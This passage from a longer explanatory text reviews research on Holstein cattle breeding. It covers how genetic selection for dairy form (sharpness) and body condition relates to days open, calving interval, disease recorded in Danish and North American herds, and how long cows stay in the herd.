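Days open is a poor measure of these events because it also depends on when the farmer starts inseminating and how well he spots heat. Progesterone in milk is a better measure. The ovary produces this hormone after ovulation, so regular milk samples show when a cow's cycles have resumed. Royal, Pryce and colleagues (2002), in *The genetic relationship between commencement of luteal activity and calving interval*, studied the time from calving to this point in British cows. Its heritability was 0.16 to 0.23, compared with less than 0.05 for the usual fertility records. Its genetic correlation with average body condition was −0.84, so cows with an inherited tendency to be thin took much longer to start cycling. In a Dutch research herd, Veerkamp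 and colleagues measured energy deficits and found that cows with an inherited tendency to larger deficits also resumed cycling later (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.60).

How much condition a cow loses seems to matter as well as how thin she is. In the herd records Dechow analysed, first-lactation cows with an inherited tendency to lose more condition after calving also had their first insemination later. The genetic correlation was 0.68, or 0.52 after adjustment for milk yield. These figures are rough, with standard errors averaging 0.18, but their direction fits the energy explanation.

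The evidence is weaker for conception itself. Across the studies Dechow and colleagues collected, the genetic correlation of body condition with days to first insemination ranged from −0.37 to −0.76, and with the number of inseminations per pregnancy from −0.03 to −0.42. They concluded that late cycling and late heat were probably the main reasons thin, sharp cows had more days open.

The timing of insemination may hide some of body fat's effect on conception, however. In Dechow's records, cows first inseminated 25 days after calving needed nearly four attempts, and those first inseminated at 175 days needed fewer than two. Fatter cows come into heat sooner, so farmers inseminate them earlier, when any cow is harder to get pregnant. Comparing cows inseminated at the same stage might favour the fatter ones more.

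### Whether milk yield is the real cause

All of these steps begin with milk production, and none depends on the shape of a cow's ribs. A sceptic could therefore argue that sharpness itself does no harm. On this view, high-yielding cows run short of energy, which makes them both look sharp and conceive late, and the classifier is only picking out the high yielders.

Milk yield explains only part of the genetic link between dairy form and days open, because the link persists among cows that give the same amount of milk. When Dechow and colleagues adjusted for yield, the genetic correlation fell only from 0.48 to 0.38. The correlation between body condition and days open went from −0.30 to −0.24. When they adjusted for dairy form instead, the correlation between milk and days open fell from 0.38 to 0.22. Milk's share of the inherited differences in days open, measured by squared correlations,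 fell from 14.4 to 4.8 per cent. They concluded that most of the unfavourable link between milk and fertility was probably due to the higher dairy form of high-yielding cows.

This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but high milk yield may still delay pregnancy. Suppose that high yield causes the energy deficit, which both makes the cow thin and delays her cycles. Dairy form would then be a measure of that deficit, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect of milk yield. Similarly, comparing only days with equally wet roads would make rain appear to have little effect on car accidents, even though the rain had made the roads wet.

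The same numbers would appear if neither trait caused the other. Some cows may inherit a tendency to use feed for milk instead of storing it as fat. They would give more milk, look sharper and run short of energy, and adjusting for either milk or dairy form would weaken the other's link with days open. Some of the remaining 0.38 could also still be an effect of milk, because the team used yield over a 305-day lactation, while the energy deficit is largest in the first weeks. Two cows with equal totals may have had quite different yields in those weeks.

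Adjusting for milk weakened the genetic link between thinness and longer calving intervals more in British data. In *Genetic relationships between calving interval and body condition score conditional on milk*, Pryce, Coffey and colleagues (2002) found that the genetic correlation between body condition and calving interval weakened from −0.48 to −0.22 after the adjustment. That is a drop of more than half, compared with a fifth in the American data.

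Breeding experiments are better evidence than statistical adjustments because the researchers decide what to select for. Since 1973, staff at the Langhill research centre had chosen bulls with either high or average genetic merit for milk fat and protein. *The relationship between body condition score and reproductive performance* (Pryce, Coffey and Simm, 2001) analysed 1,211 records from 534 of these cows. The high-merit cows were thinner and lost more condition after calving. Thinner cows had poorer fertility, especially in the high-merit line, and thinness was still linked to poorer fertility after adjustment for yield. The researchers also randomly assigned cows to a diet with about 3,000 kg of concentrates a year or one with half as much. They found no significant sign that the difference between the lines depended on diet, so the richer diet did not clearly reduce the high-merit cows'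 disadvantage.

Dechow cites a similar experiment in which researchers bred one line of cows for yield and kept another at the genetic level of 1964. The high-yield cows had higher dairy form scores. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that selecting for milk yield produces thin, sharp cows even when judges and classifiers have no influence on breeding.

These findings can't show how much a preference for sharpness adds. Measuring that would require breeding one line for high dairy form and another for low, while keeping milk yield the same in both. Dechow and colleagues cite no such experiment.

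### The cost of one step in milk or in sharpness

The genetic correlations can be used to predict the effects of breeding for each trait, even without knowing which trait causes which. Selecting for one trait also changes the traits linked to it, whatever the reason for the link. If breeders raise one trait by one genetic standard deviation, a linked trait should change by its own genetic standard deviation times the genetic correlation between the two.

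The example below uses Dechow's standard deviations of 3.19 points for dairy form and 2.68 points for body condition. For days open, it uses 8 days, which is only illustrative and is midway between two European studies' estimates of 7 and 9 days for calving interval.

| Breeders raise | Dairy form | Body condition | Days open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk yield by one standard deviation | +1.6 points | −0.7 points | +3.0 days |
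| Dairy form by one standard deviation | +3.2 points | −2.0 points | +3.8 days |

An increase of one standard deviation in dairy form comes with nearly three times as much loss of body condition as the same increase in milk, but only about a quarter more delay in pregnancy. The ratio between the delays doesn't depend on the standard deviation used for days open. With 7 days instead of 8, the delays would be 2.7 days for milk and 3.4 days for dairy form. Selecting for dairy form is an inefficient way to breed for milk, because it brings the longer delay and only half a standard deviation of extra milk.

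An effect of three or four days accumulates over generations of selection. Milk yield and dairy form both have a heritability of 0.25, so breeders who choose parents on one record each, with a selection intensity of 1, shift the selected trait by half a genetic standard deviation per generation. Selecting on milk would therefore add about 1.5 days per generation, and selecting on dairy form about 1.9.

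The two effects overlap, so a breeder who selects on both can't add them. If the breeder selected for milk but kept dairy form constant, and the evaluations of both traits were accurate, milk would rise by √(1 − 0.49²), or 0.87 standard deviations, instead of the 1 expected from selecting for milk alone. Days open would rise by (0.38 − 0.49 × 0.48) / 0.87, or 0.17 standard deviations, which is about 1.3 days instead of 3.0. The breeder would give up 13 per cent of the extra milk and avoid more than half of the delay.

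Keeping body condition constant would do much less. By the same method and with the same American correlations, days open would rise by 2.5 days, so the breeder would avoid only about a sixth of the delay. Pryce and colleagues did a comparable calculation with British figures. For each standard deviation of the selection index, selection for milk alone raised milk yield by 768 kg, lengthened the calving interval by 4.46 days and reduced body condition by 0.41 units. When they allowed no change in condition, milk yield rose by 653 kg and the calving interval by 3.20 days. Part of the difference in calving interval comes from the smaller gain in milk, since the increase per 1,000 kg of milk fell only from 5.8 days to 4.9. They concluded that holding body condition constant would slow the decline in fertility but was unlikely to stop it.

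On these figures, selection for milk would have lengthened days open even if every breeder had ignored dairy form. The American correlations suggest that breeders could have avoided much of this increase by keeping cows from getting sharper, and that those who sought sharp cows added to it. How much they added depends on how strongly they selected for sharpness, which can't be determined from the correlations.

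### Why body condition added nothing

Dechow and colleagues found that the genetic correlation between body condition and days open was zero after adjustment for dairy form, while the correlation between dairy form and days open was still 0.40 after adjustment for body condition. This is odd, because if a shortage of energy delays pregnancy, a score for fat ought to predict the delay better than a score for open ribs.

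Body condition has a genetic correlation of −0.73 with dairy form, and dairy form has a genetic correlation of 0.48 with days open. If body condition were linked to days open only through what it shares with dairy form, its correlation with days open would be −0.73 × 0.48, or −0.35. The actual correlation was −0.30, so body condition explained nothing about days open beyond what dairy form already explained.

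The team's explanation drew on Dechow's suspicion that many classifiers judged a cow's overall angularity and not just her ribs. Body condition scores generally came from looking only at the pelvic area. The dairy form score may therefore have reflected fat over the ribs and the front of the cow that the body condition score missed. If so, dairy form was the better measure of fat, and the scorecard gave cows more points for having less of it.

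Dechow cited a correlation of 0.87 between body condition scores and the percentage of fat in slaughtered cows, but noted that the relationship between dairy form and body composition was not well defined. He also offered another explanation: classifiers may have been worse at scoring body condition because it was new to them.

British results suggest that poor fertility is linked to thinness more than to angularity itself. Dechow and colleagues quote the British genetic correlation between body condition and calving interval as −0.40, a little weaker than the 0.47 for angularity, which would make angularity the better predictor in Britain too. But the abstract of Pryce's paper gives −0.49, which would make body condition at least as good a predictor. The progesterone study is stronger evidence. Body condition had a correlation of −0.84 with the delay in cycling, while Royal and colleagues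 found correlations of only −0.25 to 0.15 for the traits that describe body structure. *Genetic relationships among linear type traits, milk yield, body weight, fertility* (Berry, Buckley and colleagues, 2004) gives 0.15 as the figure for angularity.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with the others. Among Irish cows, Berry and colleagues estimated a genetic correlation of −0.84 between angularity and body condition. If this also held in the British population, the correlation between angularity and the delay in cycling would have to be at least 0.4. If angularity and body condition were less strongly correlated, as in the −0.61 that *Enhancing Genomic Prediction Accuracy for Body Conformation Traits in Korean Holstein Cattle* cites for Chinese Holsteins, a correlation of 0.15 would just be possible. Perhaps the British angularity scores depended more on bone and less on fat. Or one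 of the estimates may be wrong, since such estimates often have large errors.

The Irish data support the general link between angularity and poor fertility. The 3,058 cows were all in their first lactation on spring-calving farms and averaged 4,596 kg of milk in 240 days. Staff scanned them for pregnancy, so the records were better than most. The more angular cows were less likely to conceive at the first insemination and needed more inseminations. The same was true of the taller, wider and deeper cows, and Berry and colleagues warned that some of their standard errors were large.

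So the evidence that fat matters for fertility is stronger than the evidence that open ribs do. A cow with wide, well-sprung ribs and good flesh over them is not necessarily slow to conceive. The American scores can't show whether she is, because classifiers seem to have scored ribs and fat together.

### Negative weight for dairy form

Dechow and colleagues accepted that a classifier could give a cow some credit for dairy form in her final score, because sharp cows tend to give more milk. But they concluded that breeders who already had evaluations for milk did not need to give bulls the same credit, and that giving that credit reduced fertility.

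They therefore advised breeders to give dairy form a negative weight in their breeding goals. A breeder choosing between two bulls with equal evaluations for milk would prefer the one with less angular daughters, to slow the rise in days open that comes with selection for yield. Fertility was not the only reason for the advice, since Dechow had also linked high dairy form to disease, for which Danish farms had much better records.

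The researchers expected most commercial farmers to accept their advice to mark down bulls that sired sharper cows, because pregnancies were worth more to these farmers than final scores. But they saw that some breeders might resist after spending years working towards such cows. They thought selecting for higher body condition might be more acceptable to those breeders, although it was the weaker guide to fertility in the study's data. American selection indexes later followed the advice on sharper cows only in part.

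## Denmark: dairy character and disease records

The energy shortage that delays pregnancy can also make a cow ill, so geneticists wanted to know whether sharp cows needed the vet more often. This was hard to study in the United States, which had no central scheme for recording disease. Denmark had a national database of vets' diagnoses, milk yields and conformation scores. Danish classifiers scored sharpness under the name dairy character.

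### Records from the vet's invoice

Danish farmers' organisations had collected milk records centrally for decades, but getting vets' diagnoses into the same system was harder. In the 1990s the dairy industry reached an agreement with the vets' union. As Frandsen explains in *Presentation of Danish system of registration and use of health data*, each vet's diagnoses went to the database along with the monthly invoice to the farmer, so nobody had extra work. Nordic farmers also need a vet's prescription for medicines, so most treatments leave a record. *Prudent Use of Antibiotics in Dairy Cows*, a review of Nordic practice, describes the region's recording as quite accurate and unique in the world.

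Geneticists need records on this scale because disease is so weakly inherited. Dechow notes that the heritabilities in Denmark's national evaluations were all 0.05 or lower. More recent estimates are similar. For Chinese Holsteins, *Phenotypic and Genetic Analyses of Mastitis, Endometritis, and Ketosis on Milk Production* reports 0.09 for mastitis, an inflammation of the udder, and 0.02 for ketosis, an illness that develops when a cow burns body fat too fast. A bull needs 99 daughters with disease records for his evaluation to reach a reliability of 0.5 if the heritability is 0.04, and 199 if it is 0.02.

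The Danish records have gaps, especially for lameness. In 2008, 105 Danish farmers wrote down the illnesses they saw over two periods of two months, and researchers looked for the same cases in the database. Lind, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Validation of Nordic dairy cattle disease recording databases*, found only 37 per cent of the vet-treated leg and foot cases there. They required the dates to match exactly, which may have made the figure too low. For mastitis, a comparison that allowed the dates to differ by a week found 90 per cent of cases.

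Cases missing from the records at random mostly blur the differences between bulls. Missing cases would be more misleading if farmers called the vet sooner for some cows than for others. For example, a farmer might spend more to save a high yielder, which would make sharp cows look sicker than they are. Adjusting for yield should remove much of this bias.

### Mastitis and the other diseases

Hansen and colleagues (2002) used data on 934,639 Danish Holsteins that first calved between 1990 and 1999. Dairy character had a genetic correlation of 0.24 with clinical mastitis (cases with visible signs) and 0.41 with all other diseases combined, which included reproductive, metabolic, digestive, and foot and leg diseases. Cows genetically inclined to be angular therefore tended to have more of both.

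When the team adjusted for protein yield, dairy character's correlation with mastitis fell from 0.24 to 0.13, while its correlation with other diseases fell only from 0.41 to 0.39. Squaring these correlations gives the share of inherited differences in disease associated with dairy character, which fell from 5.8 to 1.7 per cent for mastitis and from 16.8 to 15.2 per cent for other diseases.

The usual formula for such an adjustment shows what lies behind the contrast:

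adjusted r(xy) = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²) × (1 − r(yz)²))

If dairy character is as closely linked to protein yield as American dairy form is to milk yield, with a genetic correlation of 0.49, the Danish results would imply a genetic correlation of about 0.27 between protein yield and mastitis, but only about 0.15 between protein yield and the other diseases. If dairy character and protein yield are also equally heritable, selecting for protein would raise mastitis slightly faster than selecting for dairy character would, but selecting for dairy character would raise the other diseases almost three times as fast as selecting for protein.

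Much of the mastitis in sharp cows is associated with their high yield, but almost none of their other illness is. The objection that classifiers were only picking out high yielders therefore fits the mastitis figures far better than the figures for other illnesses. As with days open, adjusting for yield can't prove that sharpness or thinness causes the illness.

Selection for better udders may also have limited mastitis. Dechow cites a line of cows bred for yield in which the cost of mastitis stayed roughly constant while the costs of metabolic and reproductive disease rose. The scorecard had no comparable protection against metabolic disease, and its marks for dairy character favored cows more prone to it.

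### Adding body condition

Lassen, Hansen and colleagues (2003) then added body condition to the comparison in *Genetic Relationship Between Body Condition Score, Dairy Character, Mastitis, and Diseases*. They found a genetic correlation of −0.16 (standard error 0.09) between body condition and mastitis. Fatter cows tended to have slightly less mastitis, but the estimate is less than two standard errors from zero.

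Dairy character, at 0.24, looks like a slightly better guide to mastitis than body condition, but the difference is too small to be sure. The 2003 study also counted only mastitis in the first 50 days after calving. Body condition records were scarcer. *Genetic Analysis of Body Condition Score in First-Parity Danish Holstein Cows* (2003), a companion paper by the same team, used 28,948 scores from 3,894 herds, or about seven cows a herd, each scored once.

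### American bulls with Danish daughters

Researchers lacked American disease records, but Danish farmers used semen from some of the same bulls as American farmers. Researchers could therefore compare a bull's evaluation for dairy form, based on his American daughters, with his evaluation for disease, based on his Danish daughters. Because the two groups of daughters had different barns, feed and farmers, any correlation between the evaluations should come from the bulls' genes.

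Rogers and colleagues (1999), in *Genetic correlations among protein yield, productive life, and type traits*, compared American type traits with disease, using 88 bulls that had Danish disease evaluations and 83 that had Swedish ones. Most of the traits had almost no connection with disease. The exception was dairy form, whose genetic correlations with more disease ranged from 0.34 to 0.73, and from 0.10 to 0.53 after adjustment for milk.

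Dechow, whose doctoral supervisor was Rogers, repeated the comparison with body condition added, using 71 bulls with sufficiently reliable evaluations for first-lactation disease. The table gives the correlations between the bulls' American and Danish evaluations. A positive correlation means that bulls with higher scores had more disease among their Danish daughters. In the last column, Dechow adjusted dairy form and body condition for each other.

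| American score | Danish disease group | Unadjusted | Adjusted for protein yield | Adjusted for the other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy form | Metabolic and digestive | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Dairy form | Feet and legs | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Dairy form | Reproductive | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Body condition | Metabolic and digestive | −0.26 | −0.32 | −0.14 |
| Body condition | Feet and legs | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
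| Body condition | Reproductive | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

With 71 bulls, a correlation must be larger than about 0.23 to be distinguishable from chance. Errors in the evaluations also make these correlations smaller than the underlying genetic ones. After correcting for this, Dechow estimated that dairy form had a genetic correlation of 0.40 with metabolic and digestive disease and 0.44 with foot and leg disease. Body condition had a genetic correlation of −0.36 with metabolic and digestive disease.

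Adjusting for protein yield made almost no difference, as in the Danish result for diseases other than mastitis. Dechow concluded that dairy form was more strongly linked to disease than body condition was. That is clearly true of foot and leg disease, which was still linked to dairy form in the second and third lactations. Metabolic disease was linked about equally to both scores in the first lactation, but by the third only its link to body condition was still statistically significant.

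Thinness can explain the metabolic link, which weakened after adjustment for body condition. The link with the feet and legs remained intact after the same adjustment, so it isn't easily explained by thinness. Dechow suggested that sharp cows may also have worse legs. In American Holsteins, higher dairy form goes with more bend at the hock (a genetic correlation of 0.35) and a slightly lower foot angle (−0.21). However, only a small proportion of lameness cases reached the Danish database, so the Danish evidence on feet and legs depends on less complete records.

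The results for reproductive disease are hard to trust. Rogers and colleagues had found genetic correlations of 0.61 to 0.64 with dairy form, while Dechow found only 0.13 to 0.16 by the same method. Both studies relied on a few dozen highly selected bulls with daughters in several countries, and these bulls may not represent the breed.

### Treatment records from North American herds

Dechow also had a small set of American disease records, which listed vets' treatments between 1994 and 1999 in herds that were testing young bulls for Genex, a breeding cooperative. He used data on 5,872 cows sired by 408 bulls. About 3 per cent of the cows, fewer than 180, had a recorded metabolic disease. The most common was displaced abomasum, in which the cow's fourth stomach shifts out of position.

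The genetic correlation with metabolic disease was 0.71 for dairy form and −0.78 for body condition. For displaced abomasum alone, the correlations were 0.52 and −0.72. When Dechow adjusted each score for the other, the correlations with metabolic disease weakened to 0.60 for dairy form and −0.49 for body condition. Only the dairy form correlation was still more than twice its standard error. Standard errors in this part of the study averaged 0.31, so its results confirm the direction of the Danish results but give little information about their size. Neither score had a clear link with mastitis.

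Only 159 of these cows had both a treatment record and a classifier's scores. Among them, the correlation between dairy form and metabolic disease was practically zero (−0.03). The genetic correlation, like the one for days open, came from comparing half-sisters.

American researchers soon turned to the records farmers kept in their own herd software. For *Genetic selection for health traits using producer-recorded data. II* (2004), they collected data on 161,622 cows in 646 herds, more than 27 times as many cows as Dechow had.

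Canadian geneticists later did the same in Québec, and in 2012 published estimates for body condition in first-lactation Holsteins. Its genetic correlation was −0.44 with metabolic disease and −0.73 with mastitis. The correlation with metabolic disease agrees with the Danish and American estimates. In the farmers' records, 8.0 per cent of cows that averaged a body condition score of 2.0 or less over the first 100 days had a metabolic disease, compared with 3.8 per cent of the rest.

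The figure for mastitis is much less secure. Two other analyses of Canadian records found correlations of only about −0.30 and −0.35, and the Danish estimate was −0.16. In the Québec records, the thin cows had slightly less mastitis than the others (8.5 per cent against 10.4). The Canadian team thought their statistical model might explain the unusually strong result. They also pointed out that mastitis can make a cow lose condition, so some of the correlation could come from illness causing thinness. A link between thinness and metabolic disease is well supported, but nobody has established how prone thin cows are to mastitis.

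### How fast disease builds up

Breeding can change how many cows fall ill, even though disease is weakly inherited. The review *Genetics of animal health and disease in cattle* gives a genetic standard deviation for mastitis of 1.2 to 7.0 percentage points across studies. The Danish correlation of 0.24 therefore implies that raising dairy character by one genetic standard deviation would add 0.3 to 1.7 cases of mastitis per 100 cows.

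The Québec figures imply a genetic standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points for metabolic disease. Each cow either has the disease or doesn't, so the variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the proportion of cows affected. Heritability is the inherited share of that variance. With 4.5 per cent of cows affected and a heritability of 0.041, the genetic standard deviation is √(0.041 × 0.045 × 0.955).

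With a selection intensity of 1, a heritability of 0.25 for dairy form and a genetic correlation of 0.40, the formula for correlated response gives an increase in metabolic disease of 0.5 × 0.40 × 4.2, or about 0.8 percentage points per generation. After five generations the proportion of cows affected would almost double, from 4.5 to 8.7 per cent. Breeders selected for many traits at once, so the actual rise from selecting on dairy form would have been slower.

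A farmer would have trouble noticing this increase, as with days open. In a herd of 100, the number of cases commonly varies by two in either direction by chance, which is more than the rise in one generation. Better feeding could also keep the number of cases steady while the cows' inherited risk rose.

The low heritability of disease slows direct selection against it. Choosing parents on one disease record each, with a heritability of 0.04, would reduce disease by 0.20 genetic standard deviations per generation. Selecting for dairy character would increase the diseases other than mastitis by 0.5 × 0.41, or about 0.21, assuming dairy character is as heritable as American dairy form. Selection for dairy character could therefore increase these diseases about as fast as selection on a cow's own disease record could reduce them.

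Marking down bulls with sharp daughters, which Dechow and colleagues advised to improve fertility, should therefore also reduce disease. Dechow thought the breed association might also need to give dairy form less weight in the final score, since a strong emphasis on it could lead breeders to select less healthy cows.

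## Whether sharp, high-scoring cows last longer in the herd

A cow that conceives late and often needs the vet should leave the herd sooner, but breeders long expected high-scoring cows to last longer. Breed associations and semen companies introduced linear scoring in the 1970s and early 1980s, and for the next two decades the industry treated type and longevity as synonyms, according to eXtension's *Genetic Improvement of Dairy Cow Longevity*, an American advisory article for farmers. Later studies disagree on whether sharp cows leave earlier or later than others.

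One difficulty is that the owner usually decides when a cow leaves. Cows can live for about 20 years, but *Analysis of Longevity Traits in Holstein Cattle* (Hu, Mu and colleagues, 2021) puts their productive life at 3 to 4.5 years at most. Farmers cull cows, mostly by selling them for slaughter, when they are ill or infertile, but also when they give little milk or a better heifer is ready to replace them. According to CDCB's *Why Do Cows Leave Earlier* (2019), American farmers kept Holsteins born in 1975 in the milking herd for 34.4 months and those born in 2016 for only 28.4, although the later cows had the inherited capacity to stay much longer.

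Holsteins' genetic ability to last in the herd therefore improved over decades when many breeders wanted sharper cows. This limits how much sharpness could have shortened cows' lives, but it doesn't rule out some harm, because breeders were also improving udders and, from 1994, could select directly for productive life.

### Findings in both directions

The main American evidence that sharp cows last longer comes from 125,887 Holsteins born before 1983. In *Use of Linear Type and Production Data*, Weigel, Lawlor and colleagues (1998) counted the months each cow spent in milk up to age seven. Dairy form had a genetic correlation of 0.41 with this measure, the highest of the 14 linear traits. *Relationships between longevity and linear type traits in Holstein cattle population* also found positive genetic correlations with longevity in southern African Holsteins, ranging from 0.22 to 0.48 for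 angularity and the udder traits, and recommended selecting for both.

Tsuruta, Misztal and Lawlor (2005), in *Changing Definition of Productive Life in US Holsteins*, found the opposite in 392,800 records of American cows born between 1995 and 1997. eXtension reports their genetic correlation between dairy form and productive life as −0.25. The Czech geneticists Zavadilová and Štipková found −0.31 for angularity.

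| Holsteins | Trait | Genetic correlation with length of life |
|---|---|---|
| United States, born before 1983 | Dairy form | 0.41 |
| Southern Africa | Angularity | Between 0.22 and 0.48 |
| United States, born 1995–1997 | Dairy form | −0.25 |
| Czech Republic | Angularity | −0.31 |

The Czech figure comes from *Combinations of Linear Type Traits Affecting the Longevity in Hungarian Holstein-Friesian Cows* (Török, Komlósi and colleagues, 2021), which cites it in support of its own results. The researchers followed 17,717 cows in four commercial herds and grouped them by angularity and rear udder height. Very angular cows with low rear udders had the highest risk of culling, and cows that lacked angularity but had high rear udders had the lowest. Among cows with rear udders of intermediate height, the very angular ones left the herd significantly sooner than those of intermediate angularity.

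Recent evidence on the overall score is more favourable. In *Effects of production, fertility, health, management and conformation scores on longevity*, Bieber, Hediger and colleagues (2026) used survival analysis to study 837,660 Swiss cows of six breeds, all scored in their first lactation. This method estimates the risk of culling at each point in a cow's life and can include cows still alive when the study ends. The table shows the results for Holsteins in two Swiss herdbooks, with the risk for "good plus" cows set to 1 in both.

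| Grade | Risk of culling, Holstein Switzerland | Risk of culling, swissherdbook |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2.14 | 2.22 |
| Fair | 1.51 | 1.49 |
| Good | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| Good plus | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Very good | 0.85 | 0.58 |

At any given time, a cow graded "poor" was more than twice as likely to leave the herd as one graded "good plus". But very few cows were graded "poor", and final score explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how long these Holsteins lasted. Yield, fertility, health and management together explained 21 to 23 per cent by the same measure. In the swissherdbook population, a cow that needed more than four inseminations had 2.31 times the risk of leaving of a cow inseminated once, so failing to conceive raised the risk about as much as a "poor" grade did.

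### How the American correlation changed sign

The link between angularity and productive life seems to have changed between the cows born before 1983 and those born in the mid-1990s. Differences between research groups are unlikely to explain why the two American estimates disagree. Thomas Lawlor of Holstein Association USA worked on both, and both used the official measure of productive life, which credits a cow with at most ten months of milk per lactation.

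Part of the change is related to milk yield. In the earlier group, yield had a genetic correlation of 0.43 with productive life because farmers were culling low yielders. This favored sharp cows, which tend to give more milk. Dechow's genetic correlation between dairy form and milk was 0.49, so if dairy form were linked to survival only through milk, its correlation with productive life would be about 0.43 × 0.49, or 0.21. High yield could therefore account for about half of the 0.41 correlation between dairy form and productive life. In the later group, the correlation between milk and productive life was −0.11, so most of this advantage had disappeared.

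Delayed pregnancy can explain why the correlation then became negative. Tsuruta and colleagues found a genetic correlation of −0.62 between days open and productive life, and Dechow found one of 0.48 between dairy form and days open. Multiplying the two gives −0.30, so late conception is enough to account for the whole correlation of −0.25. On these figures, sharp cows that conceived as soon as others would have lasted at least as long.

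But the ten-month limit exaggerates the effect. For example, two cows might both stay in the herd for about four years after first calving, with a 60-day dry period before every calving. One conceives 85 days after each calving and the other 205 days.

| | Conceives at 85 days | Conceives at 205 days |
|---|---|---|
| Time between calvings | 365 days | 485 days |
| Lactations in about four years | 4 | 3 |
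| Days actually in milk | 1,220 | 1,275 |
| Days credited, at most 305 per lactation | 1,220 | 915 |

The slower cow spends more days in milk but gets credit for 25 per cent fewer. When Tsuruta and colleagues raised the limit to 500 days per lactation, the correlation between dairy form and productive life weakened from −0.25 to −0.12, and with a limit of 999 days it was −0.08. About two-thirds of the apparent disadvantage of sharp cows therefore came from limiting the credit for long lactations. The researchers thought a higher limit might suit modern cows better, since even the cows that survived their first lactation milked for an average of 365 days in it.

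The same limit cannot explain the earlier positive result, because the choice of measure hardly mattered in the older cows. Weigel and colleagues found a genetic correlation of 0.984 between productive life with the limit and herd life without it.

The change of sign had a practical consequence for evaluating young bulls. Few of a young bull's daughters have had time to leave the herd, so in July 1994 USDA and the Holstein association began to supplement his evaluation for productive life with a prediction from his daughters' milk and type. Their formula gave dairy form a positive weight, though Weigel and colleagues warned that such weights depend on which other traits the formula contains. The formula relied on correlations from cows born before 1983, but among cows born just after it was introduced, sharpness was already associated with a shorter productive life.

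The meaning of the scores may also have changed. In *Over-time genetic correlations based on accuracy in GEBV*, Tsuruta, Lourenco and colleagues ask whether genetic correlations among American type traits change over time because of selection or how the traits are defined. If classifiers gave thinness more weight when scoring dairy form in the 1990s than in the 1980s, that alone could have made a harmless trait harmful.

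### Owners who keep cows for their looks

Sixty-three per cent of the cows that Weigel and colleagues studied were registered. A registered cow's calves can sell for more if she has a high score, which gives her owner a reason to keep her that is unrelated to her health. Her long stay in the herd then counts in the data as evidence that high-scoring cows last longer.

A hypothetical herd shows how large this bias could be. It has 100 equally healthy cows, half with high scores and half with low ones. In one year 20 leave because of illness or infertility, ten from each half. The owner has room for only 70 cows, so he sells ten more, choosing eight of them from the low-scoring half. In total, 18 low-scoring and 12 high-scoring cows leave. The high-scoring cows appear to have a third less risk of culling, although they are no sturdier. This difference is larger than the one between "good plus"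 and "very good" cows in the Holstein Switzerland herdbook.

Comparing half-sisters does not solve the problem, because an owner who likes sharp cows will keep the sharp daughters of every bull. Bulls that sire many sharp daughters will therefore appear to transmit long life, which biases the genetic correlation too. The comparison worked well for fertility because a cow's looks do not help her conceive.

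Asking farmers why they sold each cow does not help much either. eXtension describes a cow that has a difficult calving, develops ketosis and then a displaced abomasum, and later fails to conceive. Her owner keeps her until her milk no longer pays for her feed. The owner might record the reason as disease, infertility or low production, and each would be partly true.

Researchers try to remove the owner's preferences statistically. To account for culling for low yield, they compare cows that give similar amounts of milk relative to their herdmates. This gives a measure of functional longevity, a cow's ability to avoid being culled for reasons other than her yield. True longevity is how long she actually stayed in the herd. A farmer planning replacements needs to know true longevity, but functional longevity is the better guide to whether a cow's build keeps her healthy.

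Adjusting for yield does not remove the effect of culling for looks, so some researchers also compare registered herds with commercial ones, where a high score earns the owner little or no extra money. In *Relationships between type and longevity in the Holstein breed*, Larroque and Ducrocq (2001) analysed registered and unregistered French Holstein herds separately, with and without adjustment for yield. They also split each cow's score into the part she had probably inherited and the remainder. Udder traits, above all udder depth, clearly affected length of life in both kinds of herd, so owners' preference for good-looking udders cannot be the only reason cows with good udders last longer.

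No equally clear test has confirmed the evidence for sharpness. The 0.41 came from a mixture of registered and commercial cows with no adjustment for yield, so both biases could have raised it. The Swiss study has the same weakness because it used herdbook cows and did not adjust the effect of conformation for yield. The Hungarian cows came from commercial herds, where looks should matter less, and the very angular ones left sooner even though the researchers had not adjusted for the advantage of high yield. Four herds are too few to settle the question, but owners' preference for attractive cows would not easily explain that result.

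### Udders, ribs, height and fat

Udders are the part of conformation most consistently linked to survival. Weigel and colleagues found genetic correlations with productive life of 0.24 to 0.32 for the traits describing udder shape and support, and attributed them mainly to fewer injuries and less mastitis. In *Genetic Parameters for Functional Longevity, Type Traits, and Production*, Djedović, Vukasinovic and colleagues (2023) found almost no genetic link between longevity and most type traits in 32,512 Holsteins in Serbia, but a correlation of 0.38 for udder depth, where a high score means a shallow udder.

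In the Swiss results, much of the final score's value comes from the udder. Bieber and colleagues removed one section of the scorecard at a time from their model. In the swissherdbook Holsteins, removing the udder section reduced the variation that conformation explained from 1.75 to 0.76 per cent, while removing the frame and capacity section reduced it only to 1.62 per cent.

A good udder may matter even more for survival in an older cow. *Re-assessing the importance of linear type traits in predicting genetic merit for survival* (Williams, Sleator and colleagues, 2022) studied 52,447 Irish cows over up to nine lactations. The genetic correlation between surviving the first lactation and surviving the ninth was only 0.42, so the two depend partly on different genes. Only three of the 20 linear traits became more strongly linked with survival as cows aged: rear udder height, udder depth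 and teat length.

Cows with intermediate scores for dairy form may last longest in the herd. *Analysis of the relationship between type traits and functional survival* (Caraviello, Weigel and Gianola, 2004), the largest American survival analysis, covered 891,524 Holsteins that first calved between 1993 and 2000. Summarizing this and similar studies, eXtension lists dairy form among the traits with an intermediate optimum, meaning that very tight and very open cows both leave sooner than those in between.

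A genetic correlation cannot show such an optimum, because it measures only whether survival rises or falls steadily with the score. The correlation will be positive when most cows are less sharp than the optimum. If breeders keep selecting for sharpness until most cows are past the optimum, the correlation will become negative, even though each score still has the same effect on survival. This could be another reason the American correlation reversed. If so, the older research is a poor argument for breeding still sharper cows.

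Size doesn't clearly predict how long a cow lasts either. Weigel and colleagues found a genetic correlation with productive life of only 0.05 for stature and −0.13 for strength, so sturdier cows did not last longer in their data. In the Hungarian herds, cows with wide chests and deep bodies had a higher risk of culling than those of intermediate width and depth, perhaps because heavy cows put more pressure on their feet when standing on concrete. Holstein Association USA reports that extremely tall cows stay in the herd for fewer lactations and that extremely short ones give less milk over their lives.

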